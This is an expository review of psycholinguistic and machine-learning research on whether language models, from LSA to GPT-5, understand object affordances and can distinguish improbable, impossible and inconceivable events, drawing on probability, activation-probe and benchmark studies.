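Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that LSA would give the feasible and infeasible endings nearly equal scores. They checked the cosines between each ending and its setting, and between two key words, such as "leaves" and "pillow". The 24 participants, all psychology students, rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible), and how easy it was to imagine. Some rated ease of imagining first.

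| Ending | Cosine with setting | Cosine of key words | Sense, rated first | Sense, rated after imagining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | .42 | .06 | 4.32 | 4.84 |
| Infeasible | .43 | .06 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Familiar | .43 | .25 | 6.10 | 6.52 |

The students easily told leaves from water, although the cosines were almost identical. Still, they gave feasible endings only middling ratings. Glenberg and Robertson suggest this is because people's experiences differ, and someone who has seen a newspaper tear in the wind, for example, may doubt Mike's plan.

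Within each type of ending, the cosines did not significantly predict which sentences people found more sensible. Ratings of how easy the sentences were to imagine did, with correlations of .90 to .96. Glenberg and Robertson took this as support for the Indexical Hypothesis, but the same students gave both ratings to the same sentences, and "easy to imagine" may mean little more than "makes sense". The correlation does not show that the students judged the sentences by imagining the scene.

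The second experiment addressed two further objections, that matchbooks and water were just odd choices and that students exaggerated the differences because they saw all three endings together. It used the same objects in both feasible and infeasible endings, and had 40 students rate a single ending for each of 17 new scenarios. In one, Kate is cleaning up after a party. If she gets down on her hands and knees to scrape off beer stains, only the floor tile makes sense as the object she is cleaning. If she pokes a broom in the air to dislodge some gum, only the ceiling tile does. The average cosines were .31 for feasible endings and .30 for infeasible ones, but students who judged sense first rated feasible endings 5.34 on average and infeasible ones 2.25.

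So the result does not depend on some objects being stranger than others, but it could still depend on associations that LSA does not capture. People often write about floors and "hands and knees" together, so a better model of text might score the floor tile higher without having learned that nobody can kneel on a ceiling.

### Booking a table leg

The third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one version, Lori's new table slopes because one leg is too short, and she notices a pile of hardcover books. The next sentence is "She booked the leg." Readers understand that she put a book under it. In the other version, Lori is late for class, runs over to a pile of books to look for her textbook and bangs her leg on a chair. The same sentence follows, but it is hard to see what she could have done. Glenberg and Robertson again wrote the two versions so that their cosines nearly matched.

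Forty-two students rated and paraphrased uses of verbs like "booked", which already has another meaning, and new verbs like "magazined", meaning swatted a fly with a rolled-up magazine. Verbs like "booked" had an average rating of 3.78 when the action was feasible and 2.29 when it was not. The new verbs averaged 4.12 and 2.06. When the action was feasible, the paraphrases matched the intended meaning 96% of the time for both kinds of verb, compared with 99% for ordinary verbs such as "slimed". When it was not, they matched 13% of the time for verbs like "booked" and 32% for the new verbs, but this means little because those contexts gave readers no reason to think of the intended action.

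This experiment adds to the other two because "magazined" had no established meaning for the students to recall. They had to work one out from the fly, the magazine and what Sebastian, the man in the story, wanted to do.

### Whether the students already knew the answers

Glenberg and Robertson gave three reasons to doubt that students rated newspapers and leaves as sensible because they had heard of people using them in these ways. The researchers had made up uses that they themselves had rarely or never come across. They thought it extremely unlikely that anyone given the word "pillow" would reply "leaves". And the key words had a cosine of .06, indicating that they occurred in almost unrelated contexts.

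These reasons make it unlikely that the students were remembering a sweater full of leaves, but they could still have known of similar things. People have stuffed mattresses with straw and put newspaper under their jackets against the wind. The cosines came from only 37,651 passages, so they are weak evidence about whether such uses appear in a much larger collection. This is a minor problem for a study of people, who can reason from similar cases, but a serious one for later tests of models trained on much of the web.

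Burgess (2000) defended the models in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. He had helped develop HAL, the second model Glenberg and Robertson criticized, which records how close words are to each other in text. He objected that the models lacked suitable experience for these tests, and that Glenberg and Robertson had treated a theory of how people represent words as a theory of how they process sentences. In their paper, Glenberg and Robertson answer the first objection by noting that the students had no experience of leaf-stuffed sweaters either. But the students had handled sweaters and leaves, and had encountered far more language than the models had.

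One of their examples suggests that LSA failed for reasons unrelated to the body. After a sentence about classical conditioning, they compared "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli" with the same sentence ending in "two types of Pavlov". LSA scored the sensible version .36 and the nonsensical one .38, though people don't need hands or eyes to reject "two types of Pavlov". A method that averages word vectors also ignores word order, so it would give "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" the same vector. LSA's failure on sweaters is therefore weak evidence about what a better method could learn from text.

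### The argument that no such system could succeed

Glenberg and Robertson anticipated better methods and argued that these would fail too. They considered four ways a system of arbitrary symbols might decide whether a matchbook can cover a face. One was to combine the symbols, as people combine shapes in imagination, but a string of ones and zeros standing for a matchbook doesn't have a matchbook's shape. Another was to store enough detail to generate an image. They said the system would then be relying on the image, and the symbols would no longer be arbitrary.

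The system could instead reason from thousands of stored facts, but with enough facts it could connect almost any object to almost any use. For example, it could conclude that a matchbook can cover a face, because a matchbook is made of cardboard, cardboard can be recycled into newsprint, and newsprint can cover a face. It could also weigh facts by how often they go together, which would give this chain a low score. One reply is that a low score is not the same as nonsense, since a sensible use could also get a low score. Breaking a pencil ruins it, and pushing half of it through a tennis ball ruins the ball, but the result works as a spinner for a board game.

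This argument rules out at most four procedures, and the reply to the last one is the weakest, because a system that considers the whole context could give the pencil and ball a low score for playing tennis and a high one for playing a board game. The reply to the image proposal also makes the claim hard to refute. If symbols stop being arbitrary once they carry enough information about shape, a defender could say that any system that passed the test uses non-arbitrary symbols, even one that got its information about shape from text.

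### GPT-3 and the same scenarios

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. RoBERTa has much the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as either. The researchers measured each model's surprisal at the word for the object, such as "shirt" or "glasses". For BERT, they also compared vectors, as Glenberg and Robertson had done. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, so they took a second measure for it that included the words after the object.

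No measure from BERT or RoBERTa differed significantly between feasible and infeasible endings. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for infeasible objects (χ² = 9.125, p = .003), and the second measure gave a similar result (χ² = 6.617, p = .010). A p-value of .003 means a difference at least this large would arise about 3 times in 1,000 if feasibility had no effect. The test used only 18 scenarios, so the smaller models may have learned something about feasibility that it did not detect.

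Jones and colleagues then collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per scenario. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in these ratings (R² = .13), while labeling each ending as feasible or infeasible explained 34%. Adding the label to surprisal also greatly improved the predictions. The researchers concluded that feasibility affects people's judgements in ways that these models do not capture.

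The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Glenberg and Robertson chose endings that people would find either sensible or not, so the label is close to a summary of human opinion. Surprisal, however, depends on much besides feasibility. For example, someone who knew that leaves would work might still expect a camper to use clothes. The gap between 13% and 34% therefore reflects both what GPT-3 had failed to learn and the limits of surprisal as a measure of what it knew.

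Jones and colleagues also discuss a 2012 experiment in which Brendan Johns and Michael Jones combined vectors built from text with people's ratings of what things are like to perceive. On Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios, the combined vectors put familiar objects closest to the verb, then feasible ones, then infeasible ones, matching people's ranking. This suggests that LSA lacked perceptual information. But the model received this information as numbers, so it did not have to perceive anything.

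### What remains of the claim

Glenberg and Robertson's argument implies that a model trained only to predict text cannot distinguish feasible uses from infeasible ones, even partly. GPT-3 seems to be a counterexample, because it had learned only to predict text and still, on average, assigned feasible uses a higher probability than infeasible ones. The 13% figure doesn't change this, since partial success is enough to refute the argument. It is relevant to a different claim, that what people know about feasibility comes entirely from patterns in language.

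There are two arguments that GPT-3 is not an exception. The first is that it had read about these uses, which is possible because it trained on some 300 billion tokens and Glenberg and Robertson had put their scenarios on a public web page. The second is that GPT-3 had learned finer associations than LSA had, such as that "shirt" goes with drying more than "glasses" does. Jones and colleagues have some evidence against this second argument. A model that relied on association should have given "towel" a higher probability than "shirt", and GPT-3 showed no such significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few scenarios. Experiments that set relatedness against possibility test the idea more directly.

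In *It takes a body to understand the world*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, Glenberg and Cameron Jones, the GPT-3 study's lead author, wrote that GPT-3 can only "fake" affordances if it has come across something similar in its training text. The 2000 paper had treated the ability to tell sensible uses of objects from senseless ones as the test of a theory of meaning. If a model can pass that test by faking, the claim that models lack meaning may survive their success, as Searle's does, but it no longer predicts that they will fail.

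### Facts that people rarely write down

Rejecting water as a pillow filling requires knowing that water runs through knitted cloth, which people seldom write down. They also have little reason to mention that a matchbook is smaller than a face. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this kind of problem reporting bias, meaning that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives their example of plane crashes, which appear in the news far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

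Reporting bias does affect models. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that language models made larger errors about the colors of objects when text misrepresented those colors more. But in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colors of objects. They concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some of this bias, which fits with GPT-3's success on scenarios where BERT and RoBERTa showed no effect.

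A model can sometimes infer facts that no text states. A story in which someone comes in from the rain soaked to the skin implies that water passes through clothes, and one in which someone takes a matchbook out of a pocket shows roughly how big a matchbook is. Simple counts of neighboring words would not capture most of this, but learning it would help a model predict how such stories continue.

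*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that impossible events are nearly absent from text, so models correctly give them low probabilities. This absence doesn't explain GPT-3's result as easily, because Glenberg and Robertson tried to choose feasible uses that were just as rare in text as the impossible ones.

People who write captions also leave out what is obvious, so adding pictures does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), training larger models on images and captions, or using more data, did not improve the kinds of reasoning that reporting bias affects. The researchers suggest telling caption writers to include the missing information, and caution that the trend might not hold at much larger scales.

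### Later models

Glenberg and Jones asked GPT-3 directly about three of the scenarios. It chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. GPT-4 got all three right. Three questions with two options each are a small test. GPT-4 had also trained on images and been through post-training, so its success is weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone. GPT-3's mistakes are also inconclusive, since Kauf and colleagues found that a base model's answers to direct questions can fail to show knowledge that is evident in the probabilities it assigns.

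The article also reports that GPT-4 wrongly answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. The cup would leak, but the bulb, turned upside down, would make a small glass bowl. This question is a better test than the sweater example in one respect, because cutting off the bottom reverses the usual answer, so a model that relies on the association between cups and water will get it wrong.

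*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) also reported that GPT-3 was less successful than children and adults at finding new uses for familiar objects. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) compared both models with a psychological theory of how an object's physical structure, its history and people's actions determine what it can be used for. The study found evidence of this causal structure in GPT-4 but not in GPT-3.

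Nobody seems to have published a full repetition of the surprisal analysis on a later model. Glenberg and Jones could not run it on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release the model's word probabilities. Researchers could run it on open-weight models, but the scenarios have been public for about 25 years and may be in the training text. Newly written scenarios reduce that risk. On one such set, in *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), GPT-4o did about as well as people when prompted to reason step by step.

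## Whether models tell the impossible from the unlikely

In one of Glenberg and Robertson's 18 scenarios, someone fills a sweater with leaves, which is unlikely, or with water, which is impossible. Eighteen scenarios are too few to show how reliably a model tells the impossible from the unlikely, so later researchers tested hundreds of sentence pairs. Their results depend heavily on whether they measured the probabilities a model gives to sentences, its internal activations or its answers to questions.

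### Four classes of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sort events into four classes and illustrate them with ways of chilling a drink.

| Class | Chilling a drink using | What defines the class |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Ice | It is possible and common |
| Improbable | Snow | It is possible but uncommon |
| Impossible | Fire | It breaks a law of nature, but could happen in a world with other laws |
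| Inconceivable | Yesterday | It makes no sense in any world, because of an error in meaning |

In 2025, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman studied how people make these distinctions, using sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). People readily told the two classes apart, although they rated events in both as having almost no chance of happening. The difference between fire and yesterday therefore involves more than how unlikely each seems.

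Hu, Sosa and Ullman also found that language models' probabilities tended to separate the four classes and were lowest for inconceivable sentences. They estimated that the four classes are about equally common in real text, so a model could not have learned this order just from how often each class appears. But a model can get the order right on average while getting many individual pairs of sentences wrong.

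Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Several experiments use sentences in which a thing does what only a person can do, such as a car's brake giving out a parking ticket. Lepori and colleagues call this inconceivable, while others call it impossible. The choice of label is debatable, since a children's film could easily include such a brake. The distinction matters because a model that rejects the brake sentence has not necessarily learned that fire can't chill a drink.

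### Teachers and laptops

*Event knowledge in large language models* tested five pretrained models on the same kinds of sentence pairs that Kauf and colleagues later used to study instruction tuning. In 128 pairs, the implausible sentence was usually impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and in another 129 it was only unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"). The table shows how often each model gave the plausible sentence the higher probability, and how often that sentence got the higher average rating from people.

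| | Other sentence impossible | Other sentence unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| People | 100% | 95% |

One simpler method, which scores how well nouns suit a verb, reached 90% accuracy on pairs where one sentence was impossible, but did no better than chance where one was unlikely. Larger language models did better on the unlikely pairs, though even MPT, with 30 billion parameters, did not close the gap.

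The unlikely pairs were also harder because their sentences were closer in plausibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by 0.78 on average when one was impossible, but by only 0.38 when one was unlikely. The human score was perfect partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the plausible sentences in the first group at least one point higher, on a seven-point scale, than the implausible ones.

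Every pair included an ordinary event, such as a teacher buying a laptop. A model that always preferred the more ordinary event would score well in both columns even if it could not distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. Testing that ability requires comparing an unlikely event with an impossible one.

### When the impossible word fits the topic

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) made this comparison and also varied whether each word was related to the topic. One set of sentences gives different endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

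| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guest | Yes | No | No |
| Medication | No | No | Yes |
| Stamp | No | No | No |

The researchers tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Each comparison used 154 sentence pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. When both events were atypical, they gave the Mandarin pairs only to models trained on Mandarin. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

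Models did well when the possible word was typical, such as "doctor", but less well if the impossible word was related to the topic. They did worst when the possible word was unrelated and the impossible one related, as with "guest" and "medication", and every model then scored at or below chance. In another example, models assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer".

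Larger models did not do better on this comparison. In the BLOOM family, the three models with 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters did better than those with 3 and 7 billion. The researchers also tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at various points in training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons as they trained, but they never rose above chance on pairs like "guest" and "medication", and the larger ones got slightly worse, if anything.

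A further analysis estimated the separate effects of relatedness, typicality and word frequency, and found that all three influenced the models' success. The relatedness scores came from latent semantic analysis, the method that Glenberg and Robertson had found could not distinguish leaves from water. Language models are therefore still influenced by the kind of association that latent semantic analysis measures, though this does not show that it is the only influence on them.

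Suppose a model's surprisal falls by 5 bits when a word is related to the topic and by 3 bits when the word makes the sentence possible. If "stamp" (unrelated and impossible) has a surprisal of 15 bits, then "guest" (unrelated but possible) has 12, "medication" (related but impossible) has 10 and "patient" (related and possible) has 7. The model correctly gives "guest" a higher probability than "stamp", and "patient" a higher probability than "medication". But it wrongly gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest", and it would get every pair of this kind wrong even though possibility always lowers its surprisal. A score below chance therefore does not mean that a model cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Relatedness can outweigh possibility when the two conflict, so a sentence's probability is an unreliable guide to whether the event could happen.

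A word's relation to the topic affects people's predictions too. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Ross Metusalem and colleagues in which people read about visiting an art museum and waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". The last two words make no sense there, and people were equally unlikely to suggest either. But as they read, they seemed to anticipate "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush". People can half expect a word because it fits the topic, even when they know it makes no sense in the sentence.

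Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a thing takes a role that requires a living being. Such sentences can sometimes be read figuratively, or as the start of a longer sentence that makes sense, as when "discovered by the stamp" continues with "collector". Adding a period at the end reduces the second problem, and people had rated the English impossible sentences as less plausible than the possible ones. The sentence sets were small, and English and Mandarin both have a great deal of text for training. The researchers also suggest studying word frequency further, because models did better when the possible word was common and the impossible one rare.

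### Finding the distinction in a model's activations

Lepori and colleagues suspected that models know more about possibility than their probabilities reveal. They gave a model pairs of sentences from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's set and recorded its activations at the final period of each sentence. For each pair, they subtracted one list of activations from the other. Averaging the results gave a single direction for each pair of classes:

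v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is the activation vector for the sentence from one class, such as the probable one, and r₋ is the vector for its partner from the other class. Differences in topic should largely cancel out, leaving what the pairs have in common.

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, chilling a drink with ice has the activations (4, 1) and chilling it with fire has (1, 2), so the difference is (3, −1). If the difference between baking a cake in an oven and in a freezer is (2, −1), the average difference, which is the direction, is (2.5, −1). To classify a new pair, one multiplies each sentence's numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and adds the results. Cleaning a car, with activations (3, 2), scores 5.5, and cleaning a cloud, with (1, 3), scores −0.5. The higher score correctly identifies the car sentence as the probable one.

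The researchers tried this on eleven models and used other sets of sentences for the main test. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities on every distinction tested, sometimes by a wide margin. They also succeeded on pairs like those on which probabilities had failed in Michaelov and colleagues' experiment, such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope". Results were mixed in smaller models, where probabilities were better at separating the probable from the inconceivable.

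There is good evidence that the directions captured something more general than a property of one word. A direction might succeed with the traveler and the microscope just by detecting whether the last word refers to a person, but the directions also succeeded with "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where the sensible sentence ends with a thing. The two kinds of pair had separate directions, but both directions came from the same inconceivable sentences, which involved abstract things like sighs rather than things acting as people.

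This is weaker evidence about the sweater filled with leaves or water. Lepori and colleagues class the microscope sentence as inconceivable, and none of their misleading pairs compares an improbable event with a physically impossible one. They tested that distinction only on sentences that were not designed to mislead. A closer test of the sweater example would compare an impossible filling that is related to pillows with a possible one that is not.

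The distinction between improbable and impossible was also the last to emerge, both as models got larger and as one of them trained. Models first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, and then the probable from the improbable. The same order appeared from earlier to later layers within a model. Young children, too, often treat improbable events as impossible.

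The researchers then used the directions to predict how people classify events. The table gives some of their examples, with predictions based on Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability | People who called it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
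| Stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The directions had an advantage because each prediction combined scores on three of them, while the alternative used a single probability. This advantage does not fully explain the difference, since sets of three other directions from the same activations also did worse.

Scores on the models' direction that separates the impossible from the inconceivable correlated with how easily people could imagine a sentence. This has some bearing on Glenberg and Robertson's theory that people judge whether a sentence makes sense by combining actions in an imagined scene. The correlation does not mean that the models imagined anything.

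### Whether models use what the directions contain

A direction can distinguish sentences without affecting what a model writes. To test whether their directions affected the output, Lepori and colleagues added multiples of them to the activations of two models as the models completed 30 sentences. Without this change, Gemma-2-2B's completions had a child being fed with a spoon or a bottle of milk. They included a song and a video game when the model was steered toward the impossible, and a smile when it was steered toward the inconceivable.

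Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Some completions barely changed, and those meant to be inconceivable ways to hit a ball included using a bat. The researchers measured success by surprisal, which is higher when the unaltered model gives the new words a lower probability, and it generally rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But pushing a model's activations in any direction might raise surprisal, and they compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board gave much stronger evidence, because the model's predicted moves changed to fit a specific new position.

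*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested models on questions that have no valid answer, and included the missing control. One question asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined. Another asked what the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` returns, but it raises an error because numbers don't have that method. Models still gave answers such as 0 and True.

Du and Hu found a direction in models' activations that separated answerable from impossible questions before the model wrote anything. In 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, it ranked a randomly chosen impossible question above a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. Adding the direction to a model's activations made the model more likely to point out that a question was invalid, and subtracting it made this less likely. In the clearest cases, these changes altered the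 model's behavior 33 to 52 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Another language model helped label the answers, and the researchers did not check every label by hand.

Models can detect that a question is impossible and answer it anyway, evidently because tuning taught them to refuse some requests without linking refusal to this ability. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found a direction that controls these refusals. Du and Hu's direction for impossibility was almost at right angles to it, with an average cosine of 0.087. They compared six tuned models with their base versions and found that the two directions were already nearly unrelated before instruction tuning.

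Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found a similar but smaller mismatch in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The model classified each of 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It was right 55% of the time and called 58 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. When Lee scored only whether it recognized that something was wrong, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on coherent and incoherent statements, was 0.67. A simple classifier reading its activations reached 0.79, while classifiers based on the statements' wording stayed close to 0.5. However, Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls for the problematic ones, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

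"Someone chilled a drink using fire" is false, while "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" is incoherent and arguably neither true nor false. Classifiers trained on the activations of 16 open-weight models have found a signal for statements that are neither true nor false, separate from the signals for truth and falsehood. That signal might correspond to the inconceivable, but it would not pick out the impossible, because a sentence describing an impossible event can simply be false. Lee's problematic statements include both kinds. The statement that an object is red and not red is false, while "This sentence is false" is hard to call either true or false.

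### Unlikely events in unusual contexts

Whether an event is likely also depends on who is involved. Digging a hole with a fork is odd, but less odd if the digger never does things the usual way. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) compared language models with people who read stories about such characters. When the story was about a "surprising" person called Mary, people tended to read a sentence about her digging more easily if she used a fork than if she used a shovel.

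The models also gave "fork" a higher probability when Mary was called surprising rather than boring, but "shovel" remained more probable in every kind of context. The models may still have represented what kind of person Mary was, because the probability of an odd tool could be spread over many words. A hypothetical model could give "shovel" a probability of 10% and divide 60% equally among 30 odd tools. The odd tools together would be six times as likely as the shovel, but each one, including the fork, would get only 2%. The completions Liu and colleagues sampled from the models became more varied after an introduction like this, as people's did.

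Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about the story and rate from 0 to 100 how expected the tool was. They rated the fork above the shovel when the story described Mary as surprising. They did much worse with a subtler clue, the wording "What she was digging the hole with was a fork", which leads people to expect something worth mentioning. In 88% of such cases, the models rejected the unusual object in their written reasoning. They could therefore use context to revise how plausible they judged something to be, but mainly when the context made it explicit that something odd was coming.

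*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) also tested whether models use plausibility when the grammar leaves two readings open. It used Turkish sentences resembling the English "the assistant of the surgeon who was holding the scalpel", where either person could be holding it. World knowledge made one of the readings more or less likely, and native speakers chose that reading 38.9 percentage points more often when the support was strong than when it was weak. The effect on the probabilities of three language models was much weaker and less consistent, and one model's preference shifted in the wrong direction.

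Some events have no clear place on the scale. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible, although all four could do it. The best model tested was right only 57% of the time on the "somewhat implausible" events. People also disagreed most about events near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so some of these errors may come from events that have no firm answer. Overall, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

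### Why the three measures disagree

A sentence's probability reflects everything that affects what people write. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested this with variations on "John was craving a glass of cold water". They expected the ungrammatical ending "water cold" to produce the highest surprisal. Across eight models, however, strange but grammatical endings such as "cold laptops" produced higher surprisal.

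Activations let researchers separate possibility from many of these other influences. But researchers must first label example sentences, and a direction that separates the classes may not affect what the model does. Answers show what a model does when asked, but they depend on the wording of the question and on post-training, as Kauf and colleagues found with Mistral. Answers can also benefit from reasoning that a single next-word probability does not include, as with Mary's fork.

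The measures therefore support different claims. Michaelov and colleagues' results are good evidence for the critics' claim that base models rely heavily on association when they predict words, but not for the stronger claim that text cannot teach a model what is possible. A model may have learned the distinction and still give it too little weight.

Lepori and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim, at least for events in which things act as people. They count less directly against Glenberg and Robertson's claim that symbols unconnected to perception cannot capture new situations, because the experiments did not focus on new uses of objects. The headline of Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) continues "On a basic level, they do", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. A direction that separates sentences about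 cars from sentences about clouds shows that the model has learned something about which events are possible, but, like the probes of Othello boards, it does not show that the model's words refer to real cars and clouds.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's advice needs evidence about its answers. If a model advises a camper to fill a sweater with water, it doesn't help the camper that the model's activations mark the idea as impossible.

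## Reasoning about unfamiliar objects, and how to build a sound test

Models sometimes give advice that could not work. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this, used 1,683 everyday problems, most of which call for an unusual use of an object, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. GPT-4 helped write the problems, and people judged whether each had a solution. On the 1,306 that did, GPT-4 gave an efficient solution 18.9% of the time and an infeasible one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, 37.5% of the time.

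The other 377 problems had no solution, but GPT-4 often proposed one anyway. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person answered correctly 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, PaLM 2 or any of three sizes of Llama 2. People did better than GPT-4 mainly because they recognized more of the unsolvable problems. Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have biased GPT-4 too strongly toward being helpful, but they did not compare the model before and after RLHF.

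### Twenty questions about a hidden object

The MacGyver problems name every object, so a model can rely partly on what it has read about, for example, wine bottles. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hiding the object's name. In each of 1,009 games, a model sees eight actions, such as piercing something or storing a liquid, and must find the one that the hidden object makes possible. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not about what the object is for. Another model enforces the rules and answers from a description of the object. If the first model learns that the object is rigid, thin and pointed, it might conclude that the object can pierce things, without learning that it is a knife.

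| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| People | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 14B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B | 25.1–27.4% |
| A program that asks the same 20 questions every time | 24.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Nemotron 9B | 14.9–18.4% |
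| Random guessing | 12.5% |

The best model scored about 18 points below the average of five people, who played 30% of the games. These scores apply only to the models listed, not to later ones.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each question narrowed down the options. If b(a) is the probability of action a before the answer and b′(a) is its probability afterwards, then

information gained = sum over all actions of b′(a) · log₂(b′(a) / b(a))

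Suppose all eight actions are equally likely and an answer rules out four of them. The probability of each remaining action rises from 1/8 to 1/4, so the information gain is 4 × 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Three such questions would leave a single action. An answer that ruled out only one of the eight would yield log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The models' questions were fairly informative for the first five turns, but after that they yielded less and less information, and eventually almost none.

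### Poor knowledge or poor questions

A model could lose because it asks bad questions or because it does not know which properties make an action possible. The models' questions yielded less information after turn five, which suggests bad questioning because the models were still so often wrong at the end. Had they usually been right, the drop could simply have meant that few options remained, since a good player's later questions also yield little at that point.

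A player can ask good questions and still lose. Jiang and colleagues wrote a program that always asked whichever question would narrow the options most, judging each action by ten typical objects. It often settled on the wrong action, so it won only 51.2% of its games, about 5 percentage points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also failed after asking the right questions. In one game where the hidden object was a knife, MiniMax-M2.5 guessed wrong even though it had enough information to conclude that the object could pierce things.

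When Jiang and colleagues gave models the object's name and asked them to choose among the eight actions, the models were right only 54.6 to 75.6% of the time, even though they didn't have to ask any questions. These scores were well above the same models' results with the name hidden, but the difference doesn't measure how much poor questioning lowered the scores, because a name like "knife" conveys all of an object's usual properties and also lets a model recall what people do with knives. Giving a model the full list of properties without the name would better separate the effect of poor questioning from the effect of recall.

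Poor knowledge and poor questioning probably both contribute. Models won 55.2% of games about conducting heat, where learning that the object is metal is nearly enough to find the answer. They won only 3.8% of games about sinking in water, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Whether something sinks depends on its material, whether it is hollow and whether it absorbs water, and models seem to have trouble combining these. People also struggled to find good questions. At around turn 10 they tended to pick from the two or three actions they had left, and some said they could not think of a question to tell these apart.

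Some of the losses had other causes. A model lost if three of its questions in a row broke the rules, which happened in 36.4% of GPT-5 mini's games. Without those games, its score rises from 22.8% to 35.8%. Replies were also limited to 512 tokens, which may have hampered models that reason at length. The model that answered the questions agreed with human labels 93.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, ten answers in a row would all be correct only about half the time. Having GPT-5 answer instead changed the scores of the six models tested by at most 2.6 points, so wrong answers do not explain much of the gap.

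Some evidence suggests that the winning models reasoned from properties. When Jiang and colleagues showed four of them transcripts of games they had won, the models could name the hidden object less than 10% of the time, so they probably hadn't identified it and then recalled its uses. In 30 other games, the researchers changed an object's properties so that a different action became correct, for example by making a blade soft and flexible. Two models did better on the altered games and two did worse, but none chose the object's usual action in more than 16.7% of them. Thirty games are too few for a precise comparison, but a model that only recalled typical uses should have made this mistake much more often.

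### The right object but the wrong part

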